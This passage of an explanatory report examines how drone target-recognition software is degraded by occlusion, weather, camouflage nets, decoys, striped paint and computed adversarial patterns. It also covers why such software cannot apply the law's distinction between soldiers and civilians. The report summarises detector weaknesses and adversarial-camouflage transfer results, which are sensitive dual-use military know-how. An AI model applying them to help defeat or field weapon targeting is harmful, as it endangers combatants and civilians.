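van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, measured this difference at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. CLIP is a type of network that learns from pictures and their captions, and can then sort new pictures into classes that a user describes in words. The team collected about 50 photographs each of 18 kinds of military vehicle, and covered growing shares of the test photographs with grey, from nothing to the whole image in steps of 5 per cent. In some versions the grey advanced from one side or formed six vertical bars. In others it formed streaks like rain or dots like snow,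 one to three pixels across.

Write A₀ for the accuracy on clear images and A₁ to A₂₀ for the accuracy at each further step. The robustness score is then

(1 ÷ A₀) × the average of (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁) ÷ 2 over the 20 steps,

which is the average accuracy across all levels of cover as a share of the accuracy with no cover. One mid-sized network identified 81 per cent of the clear photographs correctly. It scored 79 per cent for robustness against grey advancing from the side and 81 per cent against bars, but 62 per cent against rain and 60 per cent against snow. With about 80 per cent of the image covered, bars had lowered its accuracy by 22 percentage points and rain by 60.

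The team also mapped which parts of the picture most influenced one of the networks. When simulated rain covered a fifth of the image, the influential areas began to spread from the vehicle into the background. At 70 per cent, most of them were in the background. When grey covered the image from one side instead, they stayed on the part of the vehicle that was still visible. Fine clutter may therefore lead a network to use the background shortcuts that inflated the radar scores.

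Two of the results are relevant to what a small drone can carry. Among models that differed in both size and training, the largest, with 1.88 billion adjustable parameters, averaged 77 per cent for robustness, and the smallest, with 90 million, averaged 56 per cent. The type of network also mattered. A convolutional network, which starts by examining small patches of the image, and a transformer, which relates all the patches to one another from the start, each identified 35 per cent of the clear photographs. Under snow, the transformer kept 60 per cent of its accuracy and the convolutional network kept 38 per cent. Most YOLO detectors are convolutional. If the same gap exists among detectors, which van Woerden and colleagues did not test, fine clutter most impairs the kind of software that is most common on cheap drones.

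Extra training on military vehicles improved one network's average accuracy in snow, but only when the whole network was retrained. Before this training, the network scored 56 per cent on clear images and 54 per cent for robustness to snow. Retraining only the last layer raised the clear-image score to 84 per cent according to the results table (the abstract gives 88), but lowered robustness to 36 per cent. Retraining the whole network gave 93 per cent on clear images and 45 per cent for robustness. The robustness score is relative to clear-image accuracy, so it can fall even when accuracy in snow does not. Multiplying the two scores gives the average accuracy over all levels of snow, which was 30 per cent before the extra training, 30 per cent with the last layer retrained and 42 per cent with the whole network retrained. Retraining the last layer helped only while the view was good, and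 with 30 per cent of the image covered by snow it left the network six points worse than it was without the extra training.

The team laid grey shapes over still photographs and ran each test once. A counter-drone net is more like the streaks and dots than the advancing grey, because it leaves no large part of the vehicle unbroken. But its cords form a regular pattern, and an open net covers far less of the picture than the shapes did when accuracy collapsed.

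### Real branches and camouflage nets

Another TNO team used real concealment instead of the grey shapes. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. They then gathered 303 web photographs of seven of those types in camouflage: 93 under branches and other foliage, 141 under camouflage nets or similar coverings, and 69 in multispectral camouflage, a covering meant to make a vehicle harder to detect by eye and with infrared and other sensors.

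The detector's strict AP fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most, to 54.1, followed by netting, to 60.4. Multispectral camouflage lowered it only to 75.4. According to the team, branches and nets break up the vehicle's outline, whereas multispectral coverings change its surface but leave its shape largely visible. Ordinary photographs cannot show how well multispectral coverings work against the other sensors they are meant to defeat.

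Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, and a person can still see that they contain a vehicle. The detector therefore struggled mainly to name the type, and six of the seven types have a hull, turret, barrel and tracks. A weapon that only had to recognise an "armoured vehicle" would probably score better than 56.8. That would be less useful where both armies have tanks. The test types include the German-made Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses, and the Russian T-90, and a weapon that confused them could attack its own side. From a drone 300 metres away, a vehicle would also fill far fewer pixels than it does in these photographs.

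The camouflage nets in this test lie directly on the vehicle and are meant to hide it, unlike the nets over roads, so the 26-point loss under netting does not measure the effect of road nets. The test sets also do not include farm machinery under tarpaulins or branches, which a detector trained to see tanks through cover might start to mistake for tanks.

Foliage also used to protect vehicles by interfering with drones' radio links. The Institute for the Study of War cites Beskrestnov as saying that trees in the Serebryanske Forest made radio-controlled drones very hard to fly until Russian units arrived with fibre-optic ones. The trees sometimes snag the fibre. A drone that selects its own target needs neither radio nor fibre, so trees can protect vehicles from it only by hiding them or by wrecking the drone if it flies into branches.

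### Weather, darkness and cheap cameras

Measurements of how real weather affects recognition are harder to find than accounts of it. Kyiv Post's *Russia Installs Anti-Drone Nets to Shield Supply Routes in Donetsk* notes that bad weather and dense foliage make Ukrainian drones less effective, but does not separate the effect of poor images from that of wind or lost signals.

The Kyiv Independent watched a test in western Ukraine in which a V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, photographed a parked car from every side. It sent the pictures to a D4, a cheap attack drone, whose software had to find the same car with its own camera. Light rain blurred that camera soon after launch, and the D4 strayed off course for some 20 minutes before correcting itself and reaching the car without help from its operators. One flight gives no error rate, but this one illustrates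 a problem missing from the TNO simulations. Unlike falling drops, which move between frames, water on a lens degrades every frame until it clears.

Blur also means that the pixel count overstates the available detail. If a wet lens or a noisy analogue signal smears each point over three pixels, the 13-pixel vehicle at 300 metres is reduced to about four distinguishable cells. Most of the Ukrainian footage available for training comes from cheap analogue cameras, so it matches the images from cheap drones. A developer who fits a better camera creates the opposite domain shift and has to check that the detector still works.

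Shadow changes the brightness of a vehicle's pixels without removing any, and can create a false edge across the vehicle. Thermal cameras avoid much of this problem, and work at night, because they record the infrared radiation that objects emit. But leaves block thermal radiation as well as visible light, and a vehicle that has stood with its engine off may be close to the temperature of the ground. The pixel formula applies unchanged to thermal cameras. The three TNO-led studies give no separate results for shadow or for thermal images, so a buyer cannot use them to estimate how much lost recognition a thermal camera would recover.

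### What helps, and what remains unsolved

The best-measured remedy is to train on altered pictures. Stein and colleagues prompted two open image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add camouflage to their training photographs without changing the vehicle or its surroundings. For comparison, they also drew black bars across the photographs. Training worked best when a quarter of the pictures were altered. The main results, in strict AP on real photographs, were as follows.

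| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With Qwen's edits | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With edits by a specially trained Qwen (half of the set) | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Qwen's edits recovered 13 of the 30 points lost to camouflage, without harming performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. Black bars recovered about six, so part of the benefit comes simply from training on partly hidden vehicles. Flux.2's edits scored 61.4, no better than the bars, and a detector trained only on Flux.2's pictures scored 30.0, apparently because it had learned the quirks of the editing model.

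Qwen's edits lowered the score for multispectral camouflage, which Qwen could not depict convincingly from a description. The team then trained Qwen on 14 pairs of pictures, each consisting of a real photograph of a vehicle in such camouflage and a copy from which Qwen had removed the camouflage. This raised the multispectral score above its original level but lost part of the gain on foliage. The method therefore depends on knowing what the concealment will look like, and it won't help against a new covering at least until developers have a few photographs of it.

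Extra sensors help when they fail for different reasons. In an invented example, a colour camera and a thermal camera each find 60 of 100 half-hidden vehicles. If their failures are unrelated, at least one camera finds 84 vehicles and both find 36. If the same branches block both cameras, both figures move towards 60 and the second camera adds almost nothing. When the cameras disagree, the designer must choose between accepting an object that either one reports, which combines their false alarms, and requiring both to agree, which can miss most of the vehicles. Every sensor also adds weight and cost to a single-use drone.

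Software can also combine frames over time. A moving drone sees different parts of a vehicle through the gaps in a treeline, and thin lines that are invisible in one frame may stand out when they shift against the background. *Fast, Accurate Thin-Structure Obstacle Detection for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2017) used video this way to find wires and branches, which ordinary methods miss because they cover so little of a single image. *UCorr* (2025) compares successive frames inside a neural network and reports better wire detection than earlier methods. Flying past reveals less when camouflage lies on the vehicle, because the two move together.

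Tracking also depends on identifying the target correctly at the start. With lock-on guidance, a pilot does this, and the tracker only has to keep following the vehicle when it passes behind a tree. A weapon that selects its own target has to make the first identification, often when the object is smallest in the image. If it mistakes a tractor for a truck, a good tracker will keep following the tractor. The software can recheck the class as the drone approaches and the object covers more pixels, but this only helps if the designers let it break off the attack. In the 60-degree example, most of the useful detail arrives in the last three seconds of the dive.

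The V-BAT's method avoids part of this difficulty because the attack drone compares what it sees with recent pictures of one particular object instead of trying to recognise trucks in general. Somebody has to choose that object beforehand, and it has to stay recognisable until the drone arrives.

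## Can decoys and painted patterns fool the software?

Rain, branches and distance hide a vehicle whether or not anyone intends it, but deception is deliberate. It takes three forms, and each harms different people.

A decoy, such as a wooden howitzer, draws a strike onto something worthless. The attacker wastes a weapon and may reveal where it was fired from, but the strike also endangers anyone who lives or drives near the decoy. According to *Voina mulyazhei* (2025), an article on the Russian news site Gazeta.Ru, a decoy has paid for itself once it attracts a single drone or howitzer round.

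A disguised surface keeps the software from recognising a real military truck. The drone flies on, and the truck delivers shells that are later fired at the attacker's own troops.

A military vehicle can also pass for a civilian one. The attacker overlooks it at first, but civilians are endangered if the attacker responds by adding delivery vans to the target list. The law of armed conflict permits decoys and camouflage, but it forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian.

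Armies used decoys to fool human eyes long before software chose targets. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, shows an inflatable Sherman tank that the Allies set up in southern England in 1944, and Yugoslav forces put out dummy tanks to fool NATO pilots in Kosovo in 1999. With autonomous targeting, a decoy or a coat of paint only has to fool the detector.

### Dummy soldiers and replica guns

On 8 November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported a new kind of decoy along roads in occupied Ukraine, made of mannequins posed as mobile fire teams. These teams shoot at drones, typically with machine guns mounted on pickup trucks. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes photographs of pickups carrying uniformed, helmeted mannequins and imitation machine guns. More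 dummies reportedly stand in small shelters and dugouts. According to UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026), the vehicles no longer run.

Russia had posted real fire teams along these roads after Ukraine stepped up attacks on supply traffic in the spring, and Ukrainian drones then began hitting the teams too. A convincing fake team might draw a drone that would otherwise hit a real one. UNN says there are no reliable data on whether this works.

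Even the purpose of the dummies is a guess. Berliner Zeitung traces the story to a twelve-second video on Exilenova+, a Ukrainian Telegram channel that suspects the dummies are meant to deceive drones that find targets by themselves. Focus, a Ukrainian magazine, notes that the original material does not state their purpose. Russian troops were already using mannequins against drones with human pilots. UNIAN's *Rosiiany rozstavliaiut na peredovii manekeny-prymanky dlia fpv-droniv* relayed a Telegraph report about them in October 2024. In Novyny Donbasu's *RF vykorystovuie manekeny proty FPV-droniv ZSU na fronti*, from June 2025, Exilenova+ itself said the mannequins were meant to distract Ukrainian operators and make them waste ammunition.

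A detector could plausibly mistake these positions for real ones. With the 60-degree camera described earlier, a person 100 metres away is about three pixels wide, and so is a mannequin. The mannequin never moves and is no warmer than its surroundings, but the software must be designed to check for both, and a real gunner may also stand still for the few seconds that the drone observes the position. The derelict pickup is even harder to reject because it is a real pickup, so a detector that labels it as one is correct.

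A decoy such as a scrapped car with a dummy on it presumably costs much less than even a cheap drone. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), a broadcaster funded by the US government, gives a reported price of $6,000 for the Hornet, the American-made drone that Ukraine uses on these roads.

Placement matters as much as appearance. Roman Nasonov, a retired Russian colonel, told Gazeta.Ru that decoys should stand where the enemy expects real targets. If the enemy knows that a battalion must have a mortar battery somewhere in its sector, the commander can prepare three sites, two of them fake. An attacker with one drone who cannot tell the sites apart then has a one-in-three chance of hitting the battery. This trick can mislead both the person who sets an autonomous weapon's search area and the software that then searches it.

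Ukraine uses decoys too. The steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had supplied the army with 250 replica guns and radars, Berliner Zeitung reports. The newspaper also cites Mykola Oleshchuk, then head of the Ukrainian air force, who said in 2024 that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air defence systems and dummy aircraft. Novyny Donbasu reports that a Russian Lancet drone struck a mock Leopard 2 tank in the Sumy region. These hits are better evidence than anything known about the roadside dummies, although the missile claim comes from the side that set out the decoys. No report says that software selected the target, so the hits show only that decoys can deceive an attacking force as a whole.

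### Striped trucks

Photographs of Russian lorries with white stripes over their dark green paint began circulating around the start of June 2026. TWZ, an American defence site, notes that the stripes cover most outside surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. The obvious explanation was that Russia hoped to confuse the software on Ukrainian drones, but specialists disagreed about whether the stripes would work.

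Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that the stripes would certainly affect a detector's performance if its training pictures didn't include them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". This is another case of domain shift, but here the enemy causes it deliberately. Both men were reasoning from how such software learns, and neither cited a test on striped trucks.

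Others doubted that the stripes would work. A Russian military channel quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) thought they were unlikely to affect current algorithms, though it added that only use in practice would show whether they did. Ukrainian analysts cited by UNIAN noted that warships in the First World War were striped to mislead optical rangefinders, and that this worked only for large ships at long distances. They saw almost no point in using stripes against machine vision. The Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Taktika ot 100 godini*, argued that the paint would hardly affect a human operator, who might not notice it through a thermal camera.

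Humphreys's argument requires only that striped trucks differ from the training pictures, so it matters little what stripes once did to naval rangefinders. The remark about thermal cameras is more important, because paint that changes a truck's colours may leave its heat unchanged. In the Royal United Services Institute's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), an expert at the British think tank says the outcome depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, how the drone combines ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint also reduces the truck's thermal signature.

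The disagreement is also about who chooses the target. According to RFE/RL, the Hornet's operator reportedly selects an object that the software may already have flagged, and the drone then completes the attack. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said that a human always authorises the strike. If so, the stripes could keep the software from flagging a truck, and the operator would have to spot it unaided. An operator watching one video feed probably would, since a striped truck is conspicuous, but one overseeing several drones might not. The paint would matter most with autonomous targeting, because there is no operator to notice the truck.

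Strike counts could give a first estimate of the stripes' effect, but no comparison of striped and unstriped lorries has appeared. Vesti.bg reports that Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, just before the stripes attracted attention. If, in a later month, a third of the lorries on a road had stripes but only a tenth of those hit did, that would suggest the paint helped, unless striped lorries also drove at safer hours or had better escorts.

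Russia had tried something similar by 2023, when photographs showed tyres on the wings of its valuable planes. RFE/RL reports that Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to identify a plane. She gave no figures. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete.

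### Geometry, texture and heat

Ukraine's defence ministry says a neural network on mid-range drones can expose decoys by comparing an object's geometry, surface and engine heat (Konyk, 2026, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*). Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* and RBC-Ukraine relay the same announcement, so the three articles amount to one source, and none reports a test.

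CSIS writes that AI counters decoys that can deceive the human eye, but the same study lists decoys among the most pressing problems for automatic target recognition. These statements can both be true if software catches some decoys and mistakes others for real targets, but CSIS gives no error rate for either. The nearest official figure is from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. Its *Smart weapons* reports that a system called Avengers Labs detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in the army's video streams. This implies that the system misses 30 per cent, but the figure doesn't show how many decoys it accepts as real.

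Geometry is the simplest of the three cues. If the software knows its distance from an object, it can convert pixels into metres and compare the object's length, height and proportions with those of a real tank. An inflatable may bulge where steel would be flat, and its barrel may sag. A flat outline painted on concrete should be easy to reject, because it doesn't change in appearance the way a solid object would as the drone flies past.

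Camera resolution limits how early the software can spot a decoy. In the 640-pixel camera, one pixel covers about 54 centimetres at 300 metres, so a 10-centimetre bulge is invisible. At 50 metres a pixel covers 9 centimetres, but a drone diving at 100 kilometres an hour is then 1.8 seconds from impact. A better camera gives the software more time, but better decoys take that advantage away. Gazeta.Ru describes rigid replicas assembled from dozens or even hundreds of parts, which look more like the real thing than inflatables do.

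Surface texture could reveal a decoy, because rubberised fabric and fresh plywood look different from worn, dusty steel. But detecting texture takes even more pixels than detecting shape, and a camouflage net over the decoy would hide it. Neither cue can distinguish a broken-down tank from a working one, since both have the same shape and surface.

A drone's thermal camera can distinguish a vehicle that has just been running from a cold decoy. CSIS describes how the thermal camera on the Skydio X10D, a reconnaissance drone, helps operators judge whether a vehicle was recently active or has been abandoned. This doesn't establish whether the vehicle is real, because a real tank that has been parked all night is also cold.

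The value of a cue depends on how often it appears on real targets compared with decoys. Suppose that 40 of 100 parked tanks have warm engines, while only 5 of 100 decoys look warm, perhaps because the sun has heated them. (These numbers are invented.) Then

P(warm | tank) ÷ P(warm | decoy) = 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8,

so finding that an object is warm multiplies the odds that it is a tank by eight. Finding that it is cold proves much less. Sixty of the tanks and 95 of the decoys are cold, and 0.60 ÷ 0.95 is about 0.63, which cuts the odds by little more than a third.

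If the enemy now installs heaters and 50 of 100 decoys look warm, the first ratio drops to 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8, and warmth becomes slight evidence that the object is a decoy. Software that still treats warmth as strong evidence of a tank will rank the heated decoys above most of the real tanks. UNITED24 Media, citing Forces News, reports that many decoys have built-in heat sources and closely resemble real vehicles in infrared, and Gazeta.Ru describes inflatable tanks with heating systems that imitate a running engine. Some decoys also carry transmitters that imitate radio signals, so adding another type of sensor doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

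Checking all three cues still helps, because a decoy must then have the right shape, surface and temperature, which makes it heavier and more expensive. But a weapon that requires all three will reject every real vehicle that is cold, which in the invented example is 60 tanks out of 100.

### Patterns computed against a detector

The stripes on the Russian trucks may be only a guess. Researchers make adversarial camouflage by computing a pattern that lowers a particular detector's output. The detectors aboard military drones are secret, so the important result is how well a pattern works on models not used to compute it.

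In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern for a car to fool YOLOv3, an older YOLO model. They tested it in a driving simulator on 4,320 images covering six kinds of weather and lighting, ten camera heights from level to directly overhead, and distances of 5 to 20 metres. The scores below are average precision, with a required overlap of only 50 per cent.

| Detector | Ordinary car | Car with the pattern |
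|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (used to compute the pattern) | 52.5 | 2.3 |
| YOLOX | 74.0 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.1 | 2.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.7 | 5.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 58.8 | 2.1 |
| PVT | 73.1 | 25.2 |
| DINO | 89.9 | 74.2 |
| GLIP | 93.9 | 67.5 |
| YOLOv3, photographs of a toy car | 91.3 | 28.4 |

The pattern carried over almost completely to four of the detectors that Lou and colleagues had not used, and partly to PVT. It had much less effect on DINO and GLIP, which the team calls vision foundation models (large models trained on very broad data). The paper describes the pattern as "effectively compromising" even these systems, which overstates the effect on a detector that still scores 74. Such models might resist painted patterns better, but they would be hard to run on a small drone.

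The physical trial was much smaller than the simulation. The team put the printed pattern on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi and took about 1,200 photographs from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres from a full-sized car. They tested only YOLOv3, so the results don't show whether the pattern would work against other detectors outside the simulator. The score fell to 18.5 in normal light but only to 36.4 in low light. Neither trial tested distances close to 300 metres, where the whole vehicle spans 13 pixels of the example camera and most of a printed pattern's detail would blur away.

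Camouflage patterns are harder to design for clothing than for cars because clothing folds and the body inside it moves. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, rendered people in patterned clothes and counted how often detectors failed to find them. One pattern, computed against Faster R-CNN, hid people from that detector in 93 per cent of cases. Against seven other detectors, its success rate ranged from 40 per cent (YOLOv3) to 96 per cent (Mask R-CNN and FCOS). A second pattern, computed against YOLOv8, succeeded 67 per cent of the time against that detector and between 14 and 79 per cent of the time against the others. The lowest figure was for YOLOv9, which is from the same family as YOLOv8, so a pattern that works against one model may not work as well against a related one.

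The pattern's 78 per cent success against a detector called SSD probably includes people whom SSD would have missed anyway. SSD missed roughly a quarter or more of the people whichever pattern they wore, including old patterns that barely affected most other models. The results include no comparison with ordinary clothes, so they don't show how many people SSD would miss without any pattern.

Yan and colleagues also printed the first pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and filmed a person wearing them from a drone. They tested five detectors and concluded that the pattern stayed effective as the pose, angle and distance changed. They published the success rates only as a chart and did not state the distances. For the simulated pictures, they placed the camera between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, but a drone in a dive looks down much more steeply.

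Both studies used public detectors trained for civilian purposes, and neither team tested its pattern on a military vehicle. An army that captured an enemy drone and extracted its detector could compute a pattern against that exact model, which is usually easier than fooling a model it can't inspect. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software to prevent reverse engineering. The encryption also helps hide their detectors' weaknesses.

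### Retraining and the next trick

When a disguise becomes known, developers collect and label pictures of it, then continue training the detector until it gets them right. The detector also improves on similar pictures, but it remains as unprepared as before for a disguise that looks nothing like them. In TNO's camouflage experiment, a detector trained on artificial pictures of foliage and nets got better at finding targets hidden under foliage and nets, but its score on multispectral coverings fell.

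Humphreys expects the same from the stripes. He told RFE/RL that the classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, "after which the paint scheme could be changed and the cycle starts again". A Russian truck with black-and-white swirls had been photographed by the time his comments appeared. Brave1's spokesperson said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but gave no details.

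Who gains depends on how quickly developers retrain the detector and how often the painters change the pattern. If retraining takes two weeks and the pattern changes every six, the detector is out of date a third of the time. If the pattern changes every two weeks, the detector never catches up. Neither side publishes its real intervals. For comparison, CSIS reports that the makers of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone.

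Once a detector has learned a painted pattern, the pattern can make a vehicle easier to find. Ordinary civilian lorries don't have zebra stripes, so the detector can use the stripes as evidence that a lorry is military. Russian units would then have to repaint their lorries or accept the added risk of detection.

Training a detector to handle good decoys is harder than training it to handle painted stripes. People can easily see that a striped truck is a truck, so they can label the pictures quickly and correctly. A replica that deceives the software may also deceive the person labeling its picture, and the next version of the detector will then be trained to identify the replica as a real gun. Developers need separate evidence of what the object was, such as reconnaissance drone footage of it deflating after a hit.

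Autonomous targeting makes these lessons harder to learn. A pilot who sees an odd paint scheme can report it the same day, but a drone with no radio link sends back no pictures of the striped truck it flew past, and its makers may never know the truck was there. After some weeks they might notice that the drones were hitting fewer targets, but jamming, bad weather or light traffic could also explain that.

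Developers could prepare for future disguises by training the detector to ignore colour and pattern. That would make it less sensitive to paint, but also less able to tell an army lorry from a civilian one of the same shape. De Cubber told RFE/RL that nobody would want a detector trained on military buses to start recognising school buses. Similarly, a detector that accepts any pickup with upright figures in the back as a roadside fire team will rarely miss a real team, but it will also accept a pickup taking farm workers to a field.

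## Can software tell a soldier from a civilian, or notice a person nearby?

A detector that finds a pickup with people in the back is correct whether they are a fire team or farm workers. Whether anyone may legally attack them depends on who they are, what they are doing and who else is close by. The detector outputs only a box and a class name, which don't include that information.

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* gives the Red Cross's list of customary rules, which bind states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The two texts are very similar, but a couple of their differences matter for software.

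### What the law asks before a strike

Under the basic rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, so they have to tell these from civilians and civilian objects. Under the protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Use is hard to see from the air and can change within hours. For example, a bus may carry ammunition in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon.

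Under the treaty, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians. The treaty doesn't define doubt numerically, so designers can't look up a legally correct threshold. A detector's score may also measure the wrong thing, since "person, 0.95" indicates that the figure is very likely human but not whether that human is a civilian. Henckaerts lists no presumption of civilian status among the customary rules on civilians, so a state outside the treaty has some room to argue that it isn't bound by one.

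The law also requires precautions from those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least. A drone that dives at the first object it detects with confidence above its threshold does not compare targets in this way. Autonomous targeting also makes verification especially difficult. According to the Red Cross, quoted in Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or the precise time and place of the strike.

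Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose four civilians are standing near an army truck. If the truck is bringing the only shells for a battery that is about to fire, destroying it gives the attacker a large advantage. If it is driving home empty, the advantage is much smaller, and the same risk to the civilians may be excessive. The drone's camera records the same picture in both cases, so a detector could not tell them apart, although somebody who knows the enemy's plans might.

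The law also protects anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. Under the protocol, this means anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too wounded or sick to defend themselves. They keep this protection only if they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. DCAF, a Geneva centre for security governance, notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to kill a combatant who has surrendered.

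All these duties fall on people, not on software. The people who launch an autonomous weapon can keep to the treaty only if the weapon responds to the facts the rules depend on. According to the Red Cross's description in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), such weapons detect characteristics like heat, movement, shape or speed and compare them with a target profile that someone defined in advance. A sensor cannot measure legal status, so the profile has to use characteristics like these as substitutes.

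### One figure, several legal answers

A person holding something long at the edge of a field could be a sentry with a rifle or a farmer with a hoe. The enemy may attack the sentry, but nobody may attack the farmer.

The figure could also be a villager who has picked up a rifle and started shooting. Under the protocol, civilians lose protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so he may be protected in the morning, a lawful target at noon and protected again by evening. A single frame cannot show whether he is protected at that moment. The figure could also be a soldier holding his rifle over his head to surrender, or an army medic. Medical personnel are not combatants, and those aboard a medical aircraft may carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A uniform and a gun together therefore do not prove that a person may be attacked.

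A missing uniform is also weak evidence that someone is a civilian. Combatants must normally distinguish themselves from civilians when they attack or prepare to attack. But in conflicts where they cannot, the protocol requires only that they carry their arms openly during the fighting and while they are visibly deploying for it.

Low resolution makes even the simplest of these cases hard. In the 640-pixel camera with a 60-degree view, a rifle 90 centimetres long and 5 centimetres thick covers about 10 pixels by half a pixel at 50 metres. A hoe with a 1.3-metre handle covers about 14 pixels by half a pixel, and looks as short as the rifle if the farmer tilts it towards the camera. A sharper camera would distinguish the rifle from the hoe, but telling the sentry from the medic would still require watching what the person does for longer than a dive lasts. People get these judgements wrong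 too, though they can draw on what they know about the village.

### Bondar's assessment, a year on

CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar told The Kyiv Independent in 2025 that the software on Ukrainian drones could identify a tank, a vehicle or a human, "but not more than that". She said that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved".

Avoiding friendly troops and avoiding civilians are separate problems, and armies have more ways to work on the first. They can keep their own troops out of an area or give them a signal to transmit, but civilians have no such arrangement with either army.

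DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people, but a human must still identify which side a person is on. Company representative Vadym explained in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that the guns have no automatic firing option because soldiers on both sides may wear the same uniform. He said the company could enable automatic firing but wants more experience first to learn when it would be safe.

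By contrast, *Beyond Human Sight*, a 2024 opinion article in Eurasia Review, cites Serhii Kuprienko, the founder of a Ukrainian drone-swarm company, as saying that his drones could be programmed to identify uniforms and fire on that basis. He added that the company does not allow this, for ethical and safety reasons. No published test supports his claim. Even if it is true, recognising uniforms would not help where both armies wear the same one, and would not protect a medic or a surrendering soldier.

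Kuprienko also imagined a "kill box", an area containing only enemy targets, where a swarm could act on its own. The swarm would not have to tell soldiers from civilians, but somebody would have to establish that no civilians were in the box and know how long that would remain true.

The newer evidence doesn't overturn Bondar's assessment. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry tested drones that had to detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since January. Both show progress in finding and reaching vehicles, which was already the easier task. UNN wrote in the same month that an operator can decide which vehicle to follow, or hunt for enemy soldiers, but that AI cannot yet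 make such decisions. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, as is Bondar's remark.

### What the published experiments measured

Most detectors have a single class for people. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "person" and "military truck" as typical of the broad categories that autonomous weapons learn. Free training data has the same limitation. Most of the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues compared were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 91 classes, only one of them for people. Objects365, a larger collection, also has only one.

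The military footage in that comparison contains 5,414 labelled people, again in one class. People who appeared large in the image were the easiest objects to detect, and the only ones on which any detector scored above 60 on the strict scale. Every detector used without further training scored at least 58 on them. But people filmed from the air mostly appear small, and the same detectors did badly on small objects. Liezenga and colleagues note that a human operator would still have to assess the threat posed by whatever the software found.

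One set of 1,700 drone images includes "soldier" among its seven classes, alongside tank, vehicle, artillery, missile, radar and multiple rocket launcher. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO detector on this set. They altered the images to imitate different conditions and trained a separate model for each version.

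| Version of the images | Precision | Share of real objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 73% | 67% |
| Simulated thermal | 75% | 62% |
| Simulated night vision | 71% | 66% |
| Light fog and motion blur | 62% | 56% |

Across all seven classes together, with fog and blur, the detector would find about 56 of every 100 real objects and also accept about 33 wrong boxes. The thermal pictures contain no information about heat, because the team made them by turning ordinary photographs grey and recolouring them, so they cannot show that a soldier is warmer than a mannequin.

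The dataset has no civilian class, which matters more for this question than the scores. The software can only label a farmer as a soldier or treat him as background, and the results do not show how often it labels civilians as soldiers. Vehicle data has similar gaps. *AutoDetect* (2025) describes a collection of 1,456 images, assembled because public military data is scarce. The collection has three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. It has no class for civilian trucks, so a detector could score well on it by treating every truck as military.

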